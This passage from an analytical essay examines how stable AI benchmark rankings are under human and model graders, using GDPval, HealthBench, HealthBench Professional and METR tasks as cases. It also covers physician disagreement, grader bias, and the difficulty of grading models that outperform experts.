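The panels agree more often in the second case, but the model's score changes by 14 points. If every model's score rose by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same. To find out which case is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to regrade wins as well as losses for more than one model.

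Patwardhan and colleagues don't report repeating the whole ranking with a new panel. GPT-4o would almost certainly stay well below GPT-5, since the two are 26 points apart. The 3.8-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 is less secure. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.6 points. But nine comparisons share each task, and if those nine always came out the same way, it would be about 4.7 points. The true standard error is somewhere in between, and probably a little lower than this range suggests because both models did the same tasks.

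First place may depend on what the graders value. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 might come first if the graders checked every formula, and Claude's lead might widen if they looked first at the slides. With more than a hundred graders, individual tastes should largely average out, but a change in the grading instructions would affect everybody.

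### Physicians writing the criteria

OpenAI developed HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, much as TREC's assessors write nuggets. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its points divided by the maximum.

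OpenAI had physicians apply some of the criteria themselves to check the grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. These judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply. Most cases (94%) received judgments from two physicians, and a few from up to five.

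Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They considered the criterion met in 77% of their judgments, so two of them would agree by chance about 65% of the time. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is modest for trained people answering a yes-or-no question.

Borgohain and Mariathas quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both ranging from 55% to 75%. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can replace one physician on one case, but weaker evidence that it can replace a panel, because panel members' mistakes partly cancel out.

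The physicians' check also covered only 34 criteria, each used in many conversations. OpenAI calls these consensus criteria because at least two physicians had validated them. The scores OpenAI published in 2025 show how much the choice of criteria can matter.

| Model | Full set | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
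| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

The first two columns rank the models identically. The full set and the consensus criteria rank six of the 21 pairs in opposite orders, so tau between them is 0.43. Some of these reversals involve close scores, since five models score between 90.0 and 92.8 on the consensus criteria. But gpt-oss-20b falls from fourth place to last, six points behind the next model. The criteria on which physicians checked the grader therefore give a rather different ranking from the one people usually quote.

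### A new panel of physicians

We can't tell from these agreement figures how stable HealthBench's ranking is, and Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test it. They did estimate how much physicians differ in grading severity, and we can use that to calculate part of the answer.

Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% comes from particular combinations of physician, reply and criterion, or from chance. The variance between physicians is 0.0043, so their pass rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points.

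This 2.4% is small, but grading more cases doesn't reduce it. By the earlier formula for separate panels, severity alone gives the difference between two models' scores a standard deviation of 4.1 points with five physicians per panel and 1.3 points with 50. On the consensus criteria, o3 led o4-mini by only 1.0 point.

The calculation leaves out graders' preferences for a particular model's style, because the analysis doesn't separate them from the large remainder. These preferences might be small, or large enough to reverse the order of the closest pairs even in a crossed design.

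### How evaluators grade the models of 2026

HealthBench scores new models automatically, without physicians. OpenAI was still using it for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and on 22 September corrected the published values after a misconfigured run. Rerunning an automatic evaluation is much easier than reassembling a panel of doctors.

Scores from an automatic grader are comparable only if the grader stays the same. OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1, but the UK government software described in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* uses GPT-4o mini by default. A similar Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026), pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a smaller model trained under physicians' supervision. Like scores from separate human panels, HealthBench scores from different graders are not directly comparable, even though the conversations and criteria are identical.

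OpenAI has also released HealthBench Professional, a harder version with 525 cases drawn from clinicians' work. *InclusionMed* (2026) used it in November and reported a score adjusted for the length of the reply, since longer replies can do better with automatic graders. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, a table of published results, lists these scores from OpenAI:

| Model | Score |
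|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

The top four models are within 2.2 points of each other. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across cases, which is a guess, then the standard error over 525 cases is 1.3 points. A lead of 1.1 points would then have about a one-in-five chance of being in the wrong direction, before allowing for any bias in the grader.

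Repeating GDPval with human graders is much more expensive. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, and Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, based on median wages. If all 1,980 comparisons took that long, grading one new model would cost about $170,000.

OpenAI trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often when grading work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output, and it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended grading by human experts.

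*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used only models as judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared each AI deliverable with the human one, for tasks such as a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. When two other models also judged the deliverables, each pair of judges agreed on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts. These figures are slightly higher than the 70.8% agreement between experts, but they count only exact matches, while OpenAI gave half credit when one grader chose a tie. Three models can also agree because they share a preference that accountants don't have.

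Anyone comparing GDPval scores from 2025 and 2026 should therefore check who graded them. The human deliverables stay the same, and general harshness cancels out, as it does on Arena, because it affects both sides of each comparison. But an expert who particularly dislikes AI-generated slides marks down only the model's side. If the 2025 experts were more tolerant of such slides than the 2026 experts, the newer model will look worse than it is.

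### Models that are better than the people grading them

All this assumes that the experts can recognise better work. In some areas, models already produce work as good as or better than the experts' own, so the assumption needs testing.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the replies of the models available in September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians on HealthBench, though GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so the comparison warrants some caution. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave physicians in the relevant specialty unlimited time and let them search the web. According to the abstract quoted by Wizwand, the best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, still outscored them.

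People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write one. A patient, for example, can tell that an explanation is clear. But a physician who doesn't know about a drug interaction won't mention it in a reply or notice when someone else's reply omits it.

Suppose model A makes a subtle mistake in 30% of its deliverables, and model B makes an obvious one in 20%. Experts catch every obvious mistake but only half of the subtle ones, so they find mistakes in 15% of A's work and 20% of B's. A ranks first although it makes mistakes more often. With 1,000 tasks, A would come out ahead more than 99% of the time, whichever experts did the grading. A re-judging experiment would therefore produce a very stable but incorrect ranking.

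Adding experts helps only when they catch different mistakes and pool what they find. If each expert independently has a 50% chance of catching any subtle mistake, three experts who pool their findings will catch 87.5% of them. A's measured failure rate then rises to 26%, and B correctly ranks first. Averaging the three experts' separate verdicts would leave A at 15%. If all the experts miss the same half of the mistakes because people in their profession don't know to look for them, neither pooling nor averaging helps.

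Experts can also mark down a correct reply because it follows newer evidence than the physicians know and so contradicts their criteria. The human ceiling in document ranking arises in the same way.

A fixed human baseline also makes models harder to tell apart as they improve. If one model beats the professional's work in 90% of comparisons and another in 92%, their scores differ by only two percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second would beat the first in about 56% of direct comparisons, and evaluators would need only about a sixth as many tasks to detect the difference with the same confidence. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time. Experts would then have to choose between two very good pieces of work, and they agree least on such comparisons.

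### Tasks that are hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has faced these difficulties in research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task was to design a new evaluation of AI models, which METR's staff then scored.

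METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a yes-or-no verdict on usefulness would have given every model a score of zero. Staff also used finer descriptions, which rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. This is probably real progress, but that conclusion depends on the bar having stayed the same over the year. Arena's voters became harder to please as they saw better models. METR's staff may have too, and if so, the progress is larger than it looks.

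In another METR task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5. Human ratings are the answer key here, so there is again a human ceiling, though it matters little while models do worse than people.

Experts can still find at least some kinds of fault in models that are too capable for other tests to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, METR staff saw the model choose poor measures of success and prioritise the wrong information.

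### Giving experts a better chance

A defender of expert grading can reply that the graders in these studies worked under unnecessary constraints, and that with more time, better tools, reference solutions or narrower questions they could rank even very strong models.

Expert graders could be given more time. GDPval's experts spent under two hours checking work that takes a professional almost seven. However, more time helps only with mistakes that an expert would recognise on seeing them, and expert time is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that reference attempts by two specialists at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including grading.

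Chandak and colleagues found that reference solutions work very well for short answers with one correct value. For long work, they can help a grader notice a missing step, but their quality is limited by the skill of the person who wrote them. On HealthBench Professional, physicians' replies are now weaker than the best system's, so using them as the standard could hide the system's advantages.

The evidence that better questions might reduce disagreement is more encouraging. HealthBench's consensus process had labelled some prompts as ambiguously worded or missing information, and others as involving real medical uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these groups.

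| Type of prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no clear answer, but about twice as often when the prompt left something out. The second finding is the best support for the defender's reply, because evaluators can fix an incomplete prompt. Parry and colleagues' annotators similarly interpreted short queries in different ways. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody added the missing details to see whether physicians then agreed.

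Narrowing a question doesn't by itself ensure consistent answers. HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no questions, but a panel of three models classified 70% of them as requiring a value judgment rather than a check of facts or procedure. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding.

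Some narrow questions don't require a grader's opinion. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models on 100 tasks in electronic health records, and *InclusionMed* describes how it scores them with 670 checkpoints. Programs check whether the model has left the patient's record in the right state, and written criteria cover reasoning and documentation. A new panel of graders can't change the results of the program checks. Physicians still have to approve the checkpoints, though, and they won't ask for checks against dangers they don't know about.
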